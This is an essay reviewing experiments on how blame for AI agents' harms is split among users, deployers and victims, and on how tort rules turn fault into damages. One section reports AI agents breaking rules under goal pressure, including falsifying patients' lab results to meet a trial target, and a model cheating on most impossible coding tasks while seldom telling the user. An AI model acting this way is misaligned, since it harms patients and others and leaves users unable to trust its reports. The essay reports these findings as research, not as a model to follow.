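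This is a conjecture, and some results don't fit it. In Dawtry and Callan's research, the operator deployed the military robot himself, and participants did not reliably blame him less when the robot was more sophisticated. In the lending experiments by Nyilasy and colleagues, participants held the human more responsible when the human worked with an AI.

### Two driving studies that seem to disagree

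Awad, Levine and colleagues (2020) found that people blame a human driver more than an automated one when both make mistakes. Franklin, Awad and Lagnado (2021), in *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations*, found that people blame the automated driver more, but the two studies address rather different questions.

| | Awad and Levine | Franklin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Driver | A human and a machine share control | A human or a machine drives alone |
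| Mistake | Neither driver avoids a pedestrian | The only driver makes a mistake and crashes |
| Ratings | Each participant rates both drivers | Separate groups rate the human and the machine |
| More blame for | The human | The machine |

In the first of five studies by Awad and Levine, 786 Americans read about a car with a main driver and a backup driver whose job was to correct mistakes. When both failed, participants rated the human about 17 points higher than the machine on a 100-point scale that combined blame and causal responsibility. The gap was about 11 points when participants read about the crash in a newspaper article format, and less than 3 points when 2,000 people chosen to represent the American population judged crashes in the same format. The direction of the effect is well established, but the effect may be too small to matter much outside the original samples.

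Franklin and colleagues ran two studies, with 198 and 317 participants, on mistakes by human and machine drivers in easy and difficult situations. People blamed both kinds of driver more for mistakes in easy situations, and blamed machines more than humans overall. Participants thought the machine was slightly more likely to make a mistake, which counts against the researchers' idea that people blame machines more because they expect more of them and are disappointed. Franklin and colleagues leave open the possibility that people demand a higher standard from machines without expecting them to meet it.

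The number of drivers is probably the most important difference between the designs. Awad and Levine's second study included a fully automated car, which got a rating of 76 when it failed to avoid the pedestrian. When the machine was the main driver and a human was the backup, the machine got 60 for the same mistake. A machine backing up a human got 49. The machine gets more blame when no human shares it, which is the situation Franklin and colleagues described. The findings are compatible if a human driver takes some of the blame that would otherwise go to the machine.

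Awad and Levine found a similar drop when they compared shared control with a car run by two machine drivers, which scored 68. Both cars had a second driver who failed, so whether that driver is human seems to matter. But participants may have seen the two machine drivers as one product that failed twice.

Whether participants rated the human and the machine together or rated only the machine could also contribute. People who rate both can decide that the human should have known better, while people who rate only the machine have no human to compare it with and may judge it against a perfect driver. A single experiment could separate the two explanations by having some people rate both drivers of a shared car and others rate only one.

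It is also unclear what people mean when they blame a car. Awad and Levine asked some participants about the car and others about the company that made it, and got similar answers. They suggest that blame for the machine may be aimed at the people it represents. Participants in Sullivan and Fosso Wamba's experiments could rate all three, and they clearly distinguished George from his developers. A high blame rating for an AI is therefore better evidence that people blame the AI itself when they could also rate its maker.

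Human backup drivers may get more blame than they deserve. People who supervise automation for long periods lose track of the road and need time to refocus. *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes* reports that people still blame these drivers for crashes they could not reasonably have avoided. A user whose contract requires constant supervision of an AI agent could likewise be blamed for harm they could not reasonably have prevented.

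### From robots to AI agents

Most of these experiments concern systems much simpler than today's agents. Awad and Levine collected the data for their first two studies in 2017. Joo's participants answered in early 2022, before ChatGPT, and saw little mind in the AI they read about. An agent that writes fluent messages and explains its plans in the first person might well seem more blameworthy.

The more recent evidence is mixed. When the AI in Carro and Lagnado's stories chose to hack a bank, people blamed it more than the user, who had only asked for money, so the AI does not always get less blame than the humans. Adding a careless developer to that story raised the sum of the average blame ratings from 124 to 186, so people were not dividing a fixed amount of blame. Carro and Lagnado suggest that adding a human changes how people judge the other humans but not the AI, though their evidence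 that the user was blamed less is weak.

Mock jurors seem more reluctant to blame an AI. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, they assigned the AI any fault in only 97 of 389 judgments. An average share of 8 or 10 points for an AI, like those Joo found, may therefore come from many people who give it nothing and a few who give it a lot. The mock jurors were more likely to blame the AI in the two stories where its deployer had contributed to the harm (37% and 40% of judgments) than in the two where the deployer had not (10% and 16%). The stories differ in other ways, but this isn't what one would expect if people mainly blamed the AI instead of the deployer.

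People judging their own work may be more willing to use the AI as an excuse. Fortune (2026) describes an experiment by the consultancy BCG in which more than 1,200 human resources and finance professionals assessed a document full of errors. Those who thought a named AI "employee" had produced it found fewer errors, felt less accountable and tended to blame the AI instead of themselves. They had a personal reason to shift the blame, which an outside observer of the invoice case would not have.

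### What depends on the question

Across these designs, at least some people blame the AI, and they blame it more when it seems to plan or to act on purpose. Managers, companies and developers keep most or all of their blame when participants can rate each party freely. The results for people who act alongside the AI are less consistent.

A company's share of the fault can fall even when people blame it as much as before. Suppose an observer of the invoice case rates the firm's blame at 40, the deployer's at 80 and the agent's at 0. The firm's share is then 33% and the deployer's is 67%. If the observer later raises the agent's rating to 40 and leaves the others unchanged, the firm's share falls to 25% and the deployer's to 50%, with the remaining 25% going to the agent. A deployer that presents its agent as a colleague with a name and a personality could therefore receive a smaller share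 when people are asked for percentages, without persuading anyone that it behaved better.

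## Does delegating to a machine protect the person who delegates?

When someone leaves a decision to another person and the result is unfair, people mostly punish the one who made the decision. Bartling and Fischbacher (2012), in *Shifting the Blame*, showed this with students in Zurich who played for real money in groups of four. One player, the decider, could split 20 points equally, with 5 for each player, or unfairly, with 9 each for the decider and a deputy and 1 each for two recipients. The decider could instead hand the choice to the deputy, who then had to make it. Afterwards, one recipient could spend a point to take up to seven points away from the others. A point was worth three Swiss francs, or about $2.40 at the time.

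When deciders chose the unfair split themselves, recipients took an average of 4.27 points from them. When a deputy chose it, recipients took 3.96 points from the deputy and only 1.31 from the decider. Deciders who delegated could therefore expect to keep 5.93 points, compared with 4.80 for choosing the fair split themselves and 4.73 for choosing the unfair one. Many deciders apparently anticipated this, since 17% delegated when recipients could not punish anyone and 56% did when recipients could. Over ten rounds with changing partners, recipients continued to spare deciders who delegated, and deciders delegated increasingly often.

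Unlike a human deputy, an AI agent gains nothing from the unfair split and nobody can take points from it. In those respects it is more like a die. In another version of the game, deciders could leave the choice to a computerised die that picked the unfair split 40% of the time. Recipients took 2.98 points from deciders when the die picked the unfair split, and 4.64 from deciders who chose it themselves. The die therefore reduced the decider's punishment by about a third, compared with more than two-thirds for the human deputy. An AI agent might protect its user almost as well as a human deputy if people see it as making its own choices, but no better than a die if they see it as a tool.

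Bartling and Fischbacher propose that people punish each player according to how much that player's move raised the chance of the unfair split. If recipients had correctly guessed how everyone would play, they would have put that chance at 39% before anyone moved. Delegating to a deputy raised it to 40%, because 40% of deputies chose unfairly, and the deputy's unfair choice then raised it to 100%. The decider therefore accounts for about 2% of the total increase (1 of 61 percentage points), but received 25% of the punishment given to the pair. Recipients evidently punished deciders who delegated for something else too, perhaps for not choosing the fair split when they could have.

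Delegation can protect a decider even when it rules out a fair result. Oexl and Grossman (2013), in *Shifting the Blame to a Powerless Intermediary*, gave intermediaries a choice between two unfair outcomes. Recipients punished deciders less for acting through an intermediary than for acting directly, and they punished the intermediary more. Intermediaries who could only start a random draw did not receive this extra punishment. A user who gives an agent a target it can't reach honestly is in much the same position as these deciders.

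Leaving someone else to announce a decision is riskier. In *Shifting blame*, Garofalo and Rott had either the decider or a spokesperson tell recipients about the split. When blame could be shifted, recipients punished both the decider and the spokesperson more often and more heavily if the spokesperson announced an unfair split. This was because of how spokespersons delivered the news. A firm that decides to pursue a customer and leaves only the wording to an AI agent may be closer to this case.

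### When the machine gets it wrong

Feier and colleagues tested whether delegating to a machine protects people as much as delegating to another person. In their puzzle experiment, 76 participants chose between their own answers and another person's, and 73 chose between their own and those of an algorithm programmed to make as many mistakes as the people in the room. A computer then drew one of the ten answers that counted, and if that answer was wrong, the participant whose pay depended on it got no bonus.

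The participant whose bonus was at stake set a reward or penalty for each of four cases (success or failure, by the chooser or by the delegate) without knowing which had happened. Choosers who failed after relying on the machine received an average reward of 12.96 units, compared with 8.53 for failing on their own, a difference worth 44 cents. Choosers who failed after relying on another person received 8.26 units, compared with 7.29 for failing on their own, a difference of 10 cents that could easily be due to chance.

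So Feier and colleagues detected some protection from delegating to a machine but none from delegating to a human. This doesn't establish that machines protect people better, because a rough calculation from the published results suggests that a gap at least this large between the two groups would arise by chance about one time in five. An earlier experiment by two of the same researchers pointed the other way. *Trusting machines with morality* (Hüholt and Szech, 2026) reports that people in that experiment gave smaller rewards for delegating to a machine than to a human.

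Human delegates gave little protection in the puzzle experiment, though they gave a lot in Zurich. The most likely reason is that the Zurich deputies had chosen to be unfair and recipients could punish them for it. In the puzzle experiment, the delegate had merely made a mistake, and the person who lost the bonus could adjust only the chooser's pay. An outsider harmed by an AI agent is in a similar position, because the agent has no money to lose.

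Participants don't seem to have expected any leniency for delegating to a machine. When the delegate was a machine, 56% delegated, compared with 46% when it was a person. That difference could be due to chance, but an experiment of this size could also have missed a real difference of ten points. Participants who thought they had made more mistakes were more likely to delegate, which suggests that they mostly wanted the other person to get the bonus. Feier and colleagues worry that companies will discover the leniency themselves, especially because people who succeeded by delegating to the machine earned no less credit than people who succeeded on their own.

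### Asking for dishonesty without saying so

Delegation may also change what people are willing to ask for. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) had Americans watch ten die rolls and paid them one cent for every point they reported, so reporting a six each time earned the most. In the first study, 597 people either reported the rolls themselves or used one of three methods to instruct a simple program to report them.

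| How people reported the rolls | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Reported them personally | 95% |
| Wrote a rule for each number on the die | About 75% |
| Chose one of three sets of example reports to train the program | About 50% |
| Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

A second study let 801 people choose whether to delegate, and the percentages among those who did were almost the same. The cheating rate that Neuroscience News reported came from the dial.

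Köbis and colleagues explain the pattern by *plausible deniability*, the ability to claim, to others or to oneself, that one never asked for the dishonest act. Someone who writes rules has to state that a two should be reported as a six, while someone who turns a dial towards profit leaves that step to the program. In an interview in *Tempted to cheat*, from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, the researchers compare using the dial to telling someone to "minimize my tax burden" and looking the other way, instead of explaining how to lie on the form.

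Deniability can't be the whole explanation. People who wrote rules for the machine were less honest than people who reported the rolls themselves, even though someone who writes a rule to turn twos into sixes can't plausibly deny intending to cheat. Köbis and colleagues had not expected this. People may be more willing to cheat simply because a machine makes the false report. Participants' answers about their moral emotions showed no clear pattern, so the evidence for deniability comes from their choices.

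The dial also probably makes people look more dishonest than they were. Only one of its seven settings counted as honest, so someone who picked at random would have passed as honest 14% of the time, close to the actual result. But the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior* reports that between a third and a half of those who cheated with the dial did so to the fullest extent, which random choices can't explain. The main findings also held when Köbis and colleagues compared the numbers people reported instead of sorting people into honest and dishonest.

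The results are much less striking when people give instructions in ordinary language, as most do with today's AI agents. When 390 participants wrote such instructions for the die game, about 25% of the instructions asked for cheating, similar to the share with written rules. Participants did not ask for significantly more cheating from machines than from humans.

Köbis and colleagues did find a small difference in a tax game, in which people declared their earnings and paid 35% of the declared amount to the Red Cross. People instructing a machine wanted it to declare 82.9% of their income, and people instructing a human wanted 85.0%. Across these experiments, how people could give instructions mattered far more than whether a machine or a person received them.

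### Will the machine go along with it?

A vague instruction helps a dishonest user only if the agent infers what the user wants and does it. In the experiments by Köbis and colleagues, GPT-4 carried out 93% of fully dishonest requests in the die game and 61% in the tax game. The human agents, who earned a bonus for complying, carried out 42% and 26%. These figures are out of date, as newer models have replaced all four that the researchers tested.

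More recent models differ widely, and the wording of the request matters. In *Blind Refusal*, Pattison, Manuali and Lazar (2026) asked 18 model set-ups for help getting around rules that were unjust or absurd, or that the user had a good reason to break. The models refused three-quarters of these requests. Agents with a job to do can refuse less often. *I must delete the evidence* (2026) reports that 12 of 16 models told to protect a company's profits followed criminal instructions at least half the time, while the other four resisted.

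Li, Fung and colleagues (2025) ran the most relevant test for a user who only sets a goal, in *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents*. They gave agents 40 tasks in which breaking an ethical, legal or safety rule would help the agent reach a performance target. The user told the agent to make sure it reached the target in one version of each task, and only mentioned the target and why it mattered in the other. A panel of AI models then judged whether the agent had broken the rules intentionally.

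Averaged over the 12 models, agents broke the rules in 33% of runs when ordered to reach the target and 29% when only told about it. Claude Opus 4.7 never broke them, while Grok 4.20 did in 69% and 56% of runs. In one task, a user asked for at least 50 eligible patients to be invited to a clinical trial each day, but only 30 qualified. An agent running on Minimax-M2.7 changed the laboratory results of 25 others so that they would pass, even though the standing instructions said that patients must genuinely meet the medical criteria.

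These tasks were designed to elicit misconduct, so the percentages don't show how often agents break rules in ordinary work. They do suggest that giving an agent a goal and some pressure to meet it can produce misconduct about as often as ordering it to deliver the result. If the models that refuse openly improper requests also break rules under pressure, a user who wants something improper done may be more likely to succeed by asking for the result than by asking for the act. Nobody has shown this with the same models and tasks, but it would give people a reason to be vague besides avoiding blame.

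Users can't rely on asking a model how it would behave. In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol never chose a shortcut in 200 written dilemmas but cheated in 103 of 120 coding tasks that it could not complete honestly. It clearly explained the problem to the user in only 19 of those cases. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 did not cheat in any of their 240 attempts and reported the problem in 238.

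### A clearer conscience

Some people seem to delegate to feel better about a decision, even when nobody can punish them for it. Tontrup and Sprigman (2025), in *Strategic Delegation of Moral Decisions to AI*, asked participants to divide $10 with another person. Participants could have ChatGPT give the recipient a code needed for the payment, although this made the experiment much longer. About 35% did so, and they gave away significantly less money. The researchers had a comparison group use an ordinary program that followed the same steps, to separate the effect of the AI's apparent responsibility from the effect of the distance that any computer creates.

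Participants who generally cared more about others were more likely to involve ChatGPT, which makes it less plausible that the people who involved it were just meaner to begin with. Tontrup and Sprigman think that more caring people feel worse about keeping the money and so have more to gain from sharing the responsibility. Participants who held the AI more responsible for the payment were also more likely to involve it.

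Delegating to an AI doesn't always make people more selfish. RC Trust's *When cooperation is handed to an algorithm* (2026) describes early results from Terrucha and Köbis. Participants who delegated to an AI were more generous in a money-sharing game, but less cooperative in three games that tested cooperation. In all four games, people were more likely to delegate again if delegating had earned them more money.

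Hüholt and Szech removed the profit motive. Their participants chose between two real donations, a mosquito net for one child or vitamin A supplements for seven. They could also leave the choice to a delegate, knowing they would never learn the outcome. In the larger of two studies, with about 4,800 people in Germany and the United States, 28% delegated when the delegate was an AI and 18% when it was another participant. People who delegated reported feeling less responsible than people who decided for themselves, and the difference was larger when the delegate was an AI.

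Participants also seem to have adopted convenient beliefs about what the AI could do. Those who could delegate to an AI rated its ability to make such decisions at an average of 2.81 out of 5 when a real donation was at stake and 2.63 when the choice was hypothetical. Those who could delegate only to a human rated it 2.47 in both cases. Hüholt and Szech infer that people who want to avoid a difficult decision persuade themselves that the AI can make it. The effect is small, and even the highest average rating is below the midpoint of the scale. It's also possible that a real decision made people think harder about what an AI can do.

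In the smaller study, which mostly involved students, 44% of those who delegated to an AI said it would make a better decision, and 19% said they wanted to hand over responsibility. Among those who delegated to a human, the figures were 4% and 44%. These answers fit the idea that believing an AI decides better is convenient, because the belief appears to give people a more respectable reason for not deciding themselves.

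### "I only gave it a goal"

A user who says "I only gave it a goal" may have been surprised that the agent cheated, or may have hoped it would and preferred not to ask. Carro and Lagnado's participants seem to have assumed surprise when they blamed the user who only gave a goal much less than the one who ordered the hacking.

The best clue to what the delegator wanted may be whether the agent could have reached the goal honestly. In the die game, the rolls were fixed, so anyone who turned the dial toward profit was asking for false reports, whatever they told themselves. Most overdue invoices can be collected with a polite reminder or a phone call, so the firm's request to "get our overdue invoices paid by Friday" gives little reason to think it wanted anyone falsely reported for fraud. There would be more reason to think so if the firm had added "whatever it takes, and spare me the details",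 or had repeated the request unchanged after the agent sent a false report.

A vague instruction may also seem more innocent to its writer than to anyone else. Independent readers judged 40% of the instructions in the die game to be dishonest, while the writers described only 25% that way. Most of the disagreement was over partial cheating. The readers may have been too suspicious, or the writers too lenient with themselves, but a user can't count on outsiders to find an instruction as innocent as the user did. Köbis and colleagues add that delegating to a machine may leave more evidence than delegating to a person. An AI agent usually needs even a hint in writing, whereas an employer can give an employee one in conversation.

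A user might also say "I thought it knew where to stop", and could be sincere while still having had a motive to believe it. Observers who follow the Path Model would ask whether the user could have foreseen the harm. That depends partly on how often the agent breaks rules, which few users know. On Bartling and Fischbacher's account, giving a tempting goal to an agent that almost never breaks rules barely raises the chance of harm, but giving it to one that breaks them half the time raises it a great deal.

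The deployer is better placed to find out, and it delegates too. A standing instruction to "recover as much as possible" is as vague as anything the firm typed. The deployer also decides how users can give instructions. In the die game, this choice raised the share of people who cheated from about 25% with written rules to 85% with a dial. Köbis and colleagues recommend avoiding interfaces that make it easier for people to claim they didn't know how the machine would interpret their instructions. A deployer that gives users a box marked "goal" and no way to set limits helps produce the vague instructions it may later complain about.

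## Where does the AI's share of blame go when a jury may not blame the AI?

When mock jurors learn that they may not blame an AI, most of them assign at least part of its share of the fault to someone other than the company that deployed it, usually the user or the victim. Nguyen and colleagues call this *blame leakage*. It can be expensive for the victim because American courts use shares of fault to calculate damages, and under some rules a single percentage point can decide whether she gets anything.

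### How fault becomes money

Suppose the customer in the invoice case proves a loss of $100,000, but the jury thinks she was partly at fault, perhaps for ignoring a call from her bank. Under *comparative negligence*, the court reduces her award by her share of the fault, so she loses $10,000 if she was 10% at fault. The older rule of *contributory negligence* gives her nothing if she was at fault at all. Most states now use comparative negligence with a threshold, and a victim whose share of the fault reaches it gets nothing.

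| Victim's share of fault | Comparative, no threshold | Comparative, 51% bar | Comparative, 50% bar | Contributory negligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $100,000 | $100,000 | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| 1% | $99,000 | $99,000 | $99,000 | $0 |
| 49% | $51,000 | $51,000 | $51,000 | $0 |
| 50% | $50,000 | $50,000 | $0 | $0 |
| 51% | $49,000 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| *States with the rule* | *10* | *25* | *10* | *4 and Washington, D.C.* |

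The counts come from Matthiesen, Wickert & Lehrer's *Contributory Negligence/Comparative Fault Laws in All 50 States* (2018), a law firm's survey last updated in June 2026. In the remaining state, South Dakota, victims can recover damages only if their own negligence was slight. In The Wall Street Journal's *Comparative-Negligence Laws & Car-Accident Claims* (2026), the Stanford law professor Nora Freeman Engstrom describes the thresholds as a "knife-edge problem", because one victim can recover half their loss while another, only slightly more at fault, gets nothing.

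Another set of rules decides who bears the loss when a defendant can't pay. Suppose the customer loses $100,000 and is not at fault, the firm is 70% at fault, the deployer is 30% at fault, and the firm is bankrupt. Under *several liability*, the deployer pays only its $30,000 share and the customer loses the other $70,000. Under *joint and several liability*, she can collect the full $100,000 from the deployer. The deployer may then claim the firm's share back from the firm (*contribution*), but a claim against a bankrupt firm is worth little.

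Many states compromise here too. With a 51% threshold, a deployer with 50% of the fault for $100,000 in damages pays $50,000, but one with 51% may have to pay the full amount. Matthiesen, Wickert & Lehrer's *Joint and Several Liability and Contribution Laws in All 50 States* (2018, updated June 2026) lists seven states with full joint and several liability, 29 with a modified form and 14 with several liability only. According to Bloomberg Law's *Contributory Negligence and Apportionment of Fault*, states also differ on whether a jury may assign fault to people outside the lawsuit. Where it may, a deployer could blame a user whom the victim never sued.

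Either rule can seem unfair to someone. The law firm Kennedys gives the usual defence of joint and several liability, that leaving an innocent victim unpaid is worse than overcharging a slightly responsible defendant who has money. A Californian court, in a passage reproduced by Alexi, describes the opposite worry, that a barely culpable defendant pays everyone's share because the main culprit is insolvent. California now applies several liability to non-financial harm such as pain, but that change would not affect the customer's lost money.

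Colorado's legislature has already chosen among these rules for discrimination claims that arise from automated decisions. Under the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, courts will divide responsibility between developers and deployers based on their relative fault. According to the official summary, *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), the law applies from January 1, 2027 to decisions on matters such as jobs, housing, loans and insurance. It creates no new joint and several liability, and developers are liable only for uses they intended, advertised or otherwise provided for.

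The Colorado law also voids most contract terms that would make one of the two companies cover the other's own discriminatory conduct, so in these cases they can't leave the split entirely to their contract. The law doesn't apply to the invoice case, because nobody was deciding whether to give the customer a job or a loan.

### Blaming the AI, then losing the option

Nguyen and colleagues asked each of their 199 participants to judge two of four stories, three times over. Every story involves a loss of $100,000 and a single company that both developed and deployed the AI. One is the story of the restaurant owner whose agent deletes a neighbour's records. The others are about AI systems that produce text or sound:

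- *Fake kidnapping.* A fan clones an influencer's voice, once with AI and several times with ordinary software, and posts recordings of her pleading for rescue. A scammer plays one to her husband, who pays without calling her.
- *Weight-loss plan.* A man passes on an AI's diet plan to a friend and suggests adding a weekly fast. The friend, who has a kidney condition, ignores the plan's advice to see a doctor and ends up in hospital.
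- *Leaked manuscript.* An author emails an unpublished novel to an editor, who uploads it to an AI for feedback. The company trains the AI on the upload, other users extract long passages, and the publisher cancels the book deal.

In phase one, participants divided fault among the victim, the deployer, the user and the AI. Of the 190 who passed a reading check on both of their stories, 69 (36%) gave the AI some fault in at least one story. One participant gave the agent in the deleted-records story 65% of the fault because it had not checked with anyone, and saw no separate blame for the company, which "wasn't directly involved in the deletion". Another gave the same agent 35% but thought it could delete files only because the deployer's settings allowed it.

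Participants who thought everyday AI systems were more able to plan or to feel were hardly more likely to blame the AI in the stories. Both correlations were about 0.1, and either could be due to chance.

In phase two, Nguyen and colleagues told all participants that an AI is not a legal person and cannot bear fault. Participants then divided the fault again among the three remaining parties, with their earlier answers visible.

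### Measuring the leak

Whether blame has leaked depends on where it should have gone, and Nguyen and colleagues use two benchmarks. The *absolute benchmark* gives the AI's whole share to the deployer and leaves the other two shares alone. The leak is then whatever the victim and the user gain:

*absolute leak = (victim's new share − victim's old share) + (user's new share − user's old share)*

The *proportional benchmark* keeps the three remaining parties in the same proportion to one another. It scales each share up so that the total is again 100:

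*expected share = 100 × old share ÷ (100 − AI's old share)*

*proportional leak = (victim's new share − victim's expected share) + (user's new share − user's expected share)*

Three participants first divided blame in the manuscript story the same way, with 10% for the author, 40% for the deployer, 35% for the editor and 15% for the AI. One then moved all 15 of the AI's points to the deployer, so there was no leak. Another ended with 12% for the author, 47% for the deployer and 41% for the editor. That is an absolute leak of eight points, two to the author and six to the editor, but no proportional leak, because the three shares kept their original ratio apart from rounding. The third made a much larger change, shown here with its effect on the author's award under comparative negligence and several liability.

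| | Phase one | Absolute benchmark | Proportional benchmark | Third participant's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Author (victim) | 10% | 10% | 11.8% | 25% |
| Deployer | 40% | 55% | 47.1% | 30% |
| Editor (user) | 35% | 35% | 41.2% | 45% |
| AI | 15% | – | – | – |
| *Award if both defendants pay* | | *$90,000* | *$88,200* | *$75,000* |
| *Award if the editor can't pay* | | *$55,000* | *$47,100* | *$30,000* |

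The absolute leak is 25 points, 15 to the author and 10 to the editor. The proportional leak is about 17 points, 13 to the author and 4 to the editor. Both are larger than the 15 points taken from the AI, because the deployer also lost 10 points. This participant must have both reassigned the AI's share and rethought the case.

Nguyen and colleagues counted leaks in the 97 judgments in which the AI had received some fault. They ignored changes of up to one point, or up to a tenth of the AI's original share if that was larger. The proportional count covers only 95 judgments because in the other two the AI had received all the fault, leaving no other shares to scale up.

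| Who gained from the leak | Absolute benchmark | Proportional benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Victim only | 23 | 10 |
| User only | 31 | 13 |
| Both | 17 | 3 |
| Total | 71 of 97 (73%) | 26 of 95 (27%) |

The gap between 73% and 27% comes largely from people who kept roughly the same proportions. Under the absolute benchmark, they count as leaking blame, although they may only have made the numbers add up to 100. Courts commonly rescale shares in the same way when a defendant can't pay. In a Californian case that Nguyen and colleagues cite, the court raised two solvent parties' shares of the fault from 10% and 40% to 20% and 80% to cover an insolvent party's half.

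But the proportional benchmark can also miss leaks. Suppose a juror gives the victim 20%, the user 70%, the AI 10% and the deployer nothing. Scaling up gives the victim 22% and the user 78%, so the AI's whole share goes to the victim and the user, yet none of it counts as a leak. That result is odd if you think a company should answer for its AI. The two benchmarks therefore measure different things, and 27% is not simply a more careful estimate of the same quantity as 73%.

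Both percentages leave out the three-quarters of judgments that never blamed the AI, so they don't describe jurors in general. Of all 389 judgments that passed the reading check, about 18% leaked blame by the absolute benchmark and 7% by the proportional one. On a jury of twelve, that would be about two people by the first benchmark and about one by the second. The counts also don't subtract cases in which the deployer gained more than its expected share of blame, so they can't show whether deployers receive less than their expected share on average.

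It is also hard to tell whether people moved the AI's share of fault to others or changed their minds about who was at fault. Everyone in phase two had just learned that the AI couldn't bear fault, and no comparison group divided the fault a second time without learning this. Real jurors also never do the first phase, in which people could assign fault to the AI. Asking people to write down a number for the AI may encourage some of them to blame it, and may then make them feel that they have to reassign that amount. A cleaner test would let one group blame the AI and give another group only the three legal persons from the start, then compare how much fault each group assigns to the deployer.

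### What happens to an employee's share

Courts treat a human employee's share of fault much more simply. A vicariously liable employer takes on the employee's entire share, under a rule that Nguyen and colleagues quote from the American Law Institute's restatement of tort law. The jury can't shift any of that share to the victim.

The Superior Court of Pennsylvania's *Spencer v. Johnson* (2021) shows how much it can matter to an injured third party whether an employee's share of fault is added to the employer's. A labour union had given a car to an employee, whose husband drove it drunk and hit a pedestrian on a crossing. Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *A Fair Interpretation?* reports that the jury assigned 36% of the fault to the husband, 19% to the employee and 45% to the union. A defendant in Pennsylvania can become liable for the whole award at 60%, which none of the three had reached.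 The appeal court added the employee's share to the union's, and the total of 64% made the union liable for the whole award.

The court could do this because the jury had recorded a share of fault for the employee. A verdict form never lists a share for an AI, so a judge has nothing to add to the deployer's share. By the time the judge reads the verdict, jurors have already assigned any fault they saw in the AI to someone else or left it out.

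The comparison with employees also assumes that the AI works for the deployer. In the invoice case, the agent was collecting the firm's debts, so the firm may look more like its employer. If the editor in the manuscript story were the employer, the AI's 15 points should go to the editor, and the right division would be 10% for the author, 40% for the deployer and 50% for the editor. The 31 judgments in which only the user gained would then seem much less mistaken. Nguyen and colleagues don't commit to the view that the deployer should take the whole share, and without that view the absolute benchmark measures how far people depart from one possible rule. The leaks to the victim are harder to defend, since nobody would call the victim the AI's employer.

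### Do jurors bend the facts to get the victim paid?

Joint and several liability may tempt a juror to find a blameless deployer 1% at fault so that the victim can collect. The thresholds create similar temptations, and phase three tested whether participants would give in to them. About a third of participants learned only comparative negligence and several liability. For each of the others, Nguyen and colleagues replaced one of those rules with one that has a sharp cut-off. Everyone then divided the fault again while a calculator showed what each defendant might owe.

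The outcome was whether the final answer fell on the victim's side of the cut-off. The table compares participants who learned each rule with those who didn't.

| Rule with a cut-off | Increase in answers on the victim's side | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Joint and several liability | 0.6 points | −6.4 to 7.5 |
| Contributory negligence | 2.2 points | −2.3 to 6.6 |
| Comparative negligence, 50% bar | 4.7 points | −3.0 to 12.5 |
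| Joint and several liability, 51% threshold | 6.8 points | −1.3 to 14.9 |

None of the four increases is statistically significant, although the four rules together produced a small increase of 3.9 points. Only 10 of the 258 judgments by people who had learned a cut-off moved across it. Of the 131 judgments by people who had not learned the cut-off, 3 also crossed it, so some of the 10 would probably have crossed anyway.

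People who crossed a threshold usually gave a new fact or argument as their reason and did not mention the money. One participant who had learned about the 51% threshold raised the deployer's share in the manuscript story from 10% to exactly 51%, assuming that the company had assured the editor that uploads were safe, though nothing in the story indicates this. Another, who had learned about the 50% bar, lowered the neighbour's share in the deleted-records story from 50% to 49% and repeated the earlier explanation almost word for word. A third raised the neighbour's share from 33% to 50%, which left the neighbour with no compensation.

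Courts would find it hard to police explanations like these, because a juror who wants to help the victim and one who has honestly reconsidered would give the same reasons. Judging by the numbers, though, such jurors seem uncommon, at least when people decide alone about invented victims.

Real verdicts suggest that juries respond more strongly. *Jury Nullification in Modified Comparative Negligence Regimes* (Best and Donohue, 2012) analysed nearly a thousand negligence cases. Juries in states with a threshold were much less likely to put the victim's fault above 50%, and more likely to put it at exactly 50% or just below. Lawyers in those states may turn away clients who seem mostly to blame, which would reduce the number of verdicts above 50% even if jurors assessed fault honestly. But such screening is a weaker explanation for the cluster of verdicts at or just below 50%.

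An older experiment suggests that juries can also adjust the result by changing the size of the award. In 1995, the Illinois legislature barred judges from telling juries about the state's threshold, expecting this to save defendants money. Leibman, Bennett and Fetter (1998) tested that expectation in *The Effect of Lifting the Blindfold From Civil Juries*. Juries that knew about the threshold gave defendants more of the fault, so victims won more often. But those juries also made smaller awards, and the total cost to defendants did not change significantly. Nguyen and colleagues fixed the loss at $100,000, so their participants could not lower the damages.

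Both studies concern thresholds for the victim's fault. They don't show whether a jury under joint and several liability would give in to the temptation to assign some fault to a deployer it considers blameless.

### A special rule for careless deployers and users

Nguyen and colleagues propose an exception for generative AI. When two or more parties deploy or use such a system without reasonable care and together cause a single indivisible harm, they would be jointly and severally liable. They cite Nevada and Oregon as precedents. Both states generally use several liability in negligence cases but make exceptions for some kinds of pollution.

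The proposal works well when blame moves from the AI to a user who has no money, because the victim can still collect from the deployer. For the participant who gave the author 25% of the blame, the deployer 30% and the editor 45%, the proposal would raise the author's award from $30,000 to $75,000 if the editor had no money. In the experiment, the user gained blame in 48 of 97 judgments by the absolute benchmark and 16 of 95 by the proportional one, so the problem is common enough to matter if the pattern holds in real trials.

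The results also give some reassurance about invented fault. Of the 68 judgments by people who learned the full joint and several rule, 58 had given the deployer no fault in phase two, and only two of those changed to 10%. This is the most relevant result for the proposal, but it comes from two stories designed to make the deployer look blameless. Jurors might find it easier to add a little fault when the company's conduct is debatable. Participants also didn't know whether the user could pay, so they had less reason to look for a richer defendant than a juror who suspects the user can't.

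The exception would do nothing about blame that shifts to the victim, as Nguyen and colleagues accept. The victim's share of blame rose in 40 of 97 judgments by the absolute benchmark and 13 of 95 by the proportional one. The exception also wouldn't help when jurors clear the deployer completely. The participant who gave the agent 65% and the company nothing is the kind of juror whose view of the AI costs the victim most. That participant might well have kept the company at nothing in phase two, and a company with no fault owes nothing under this rule.

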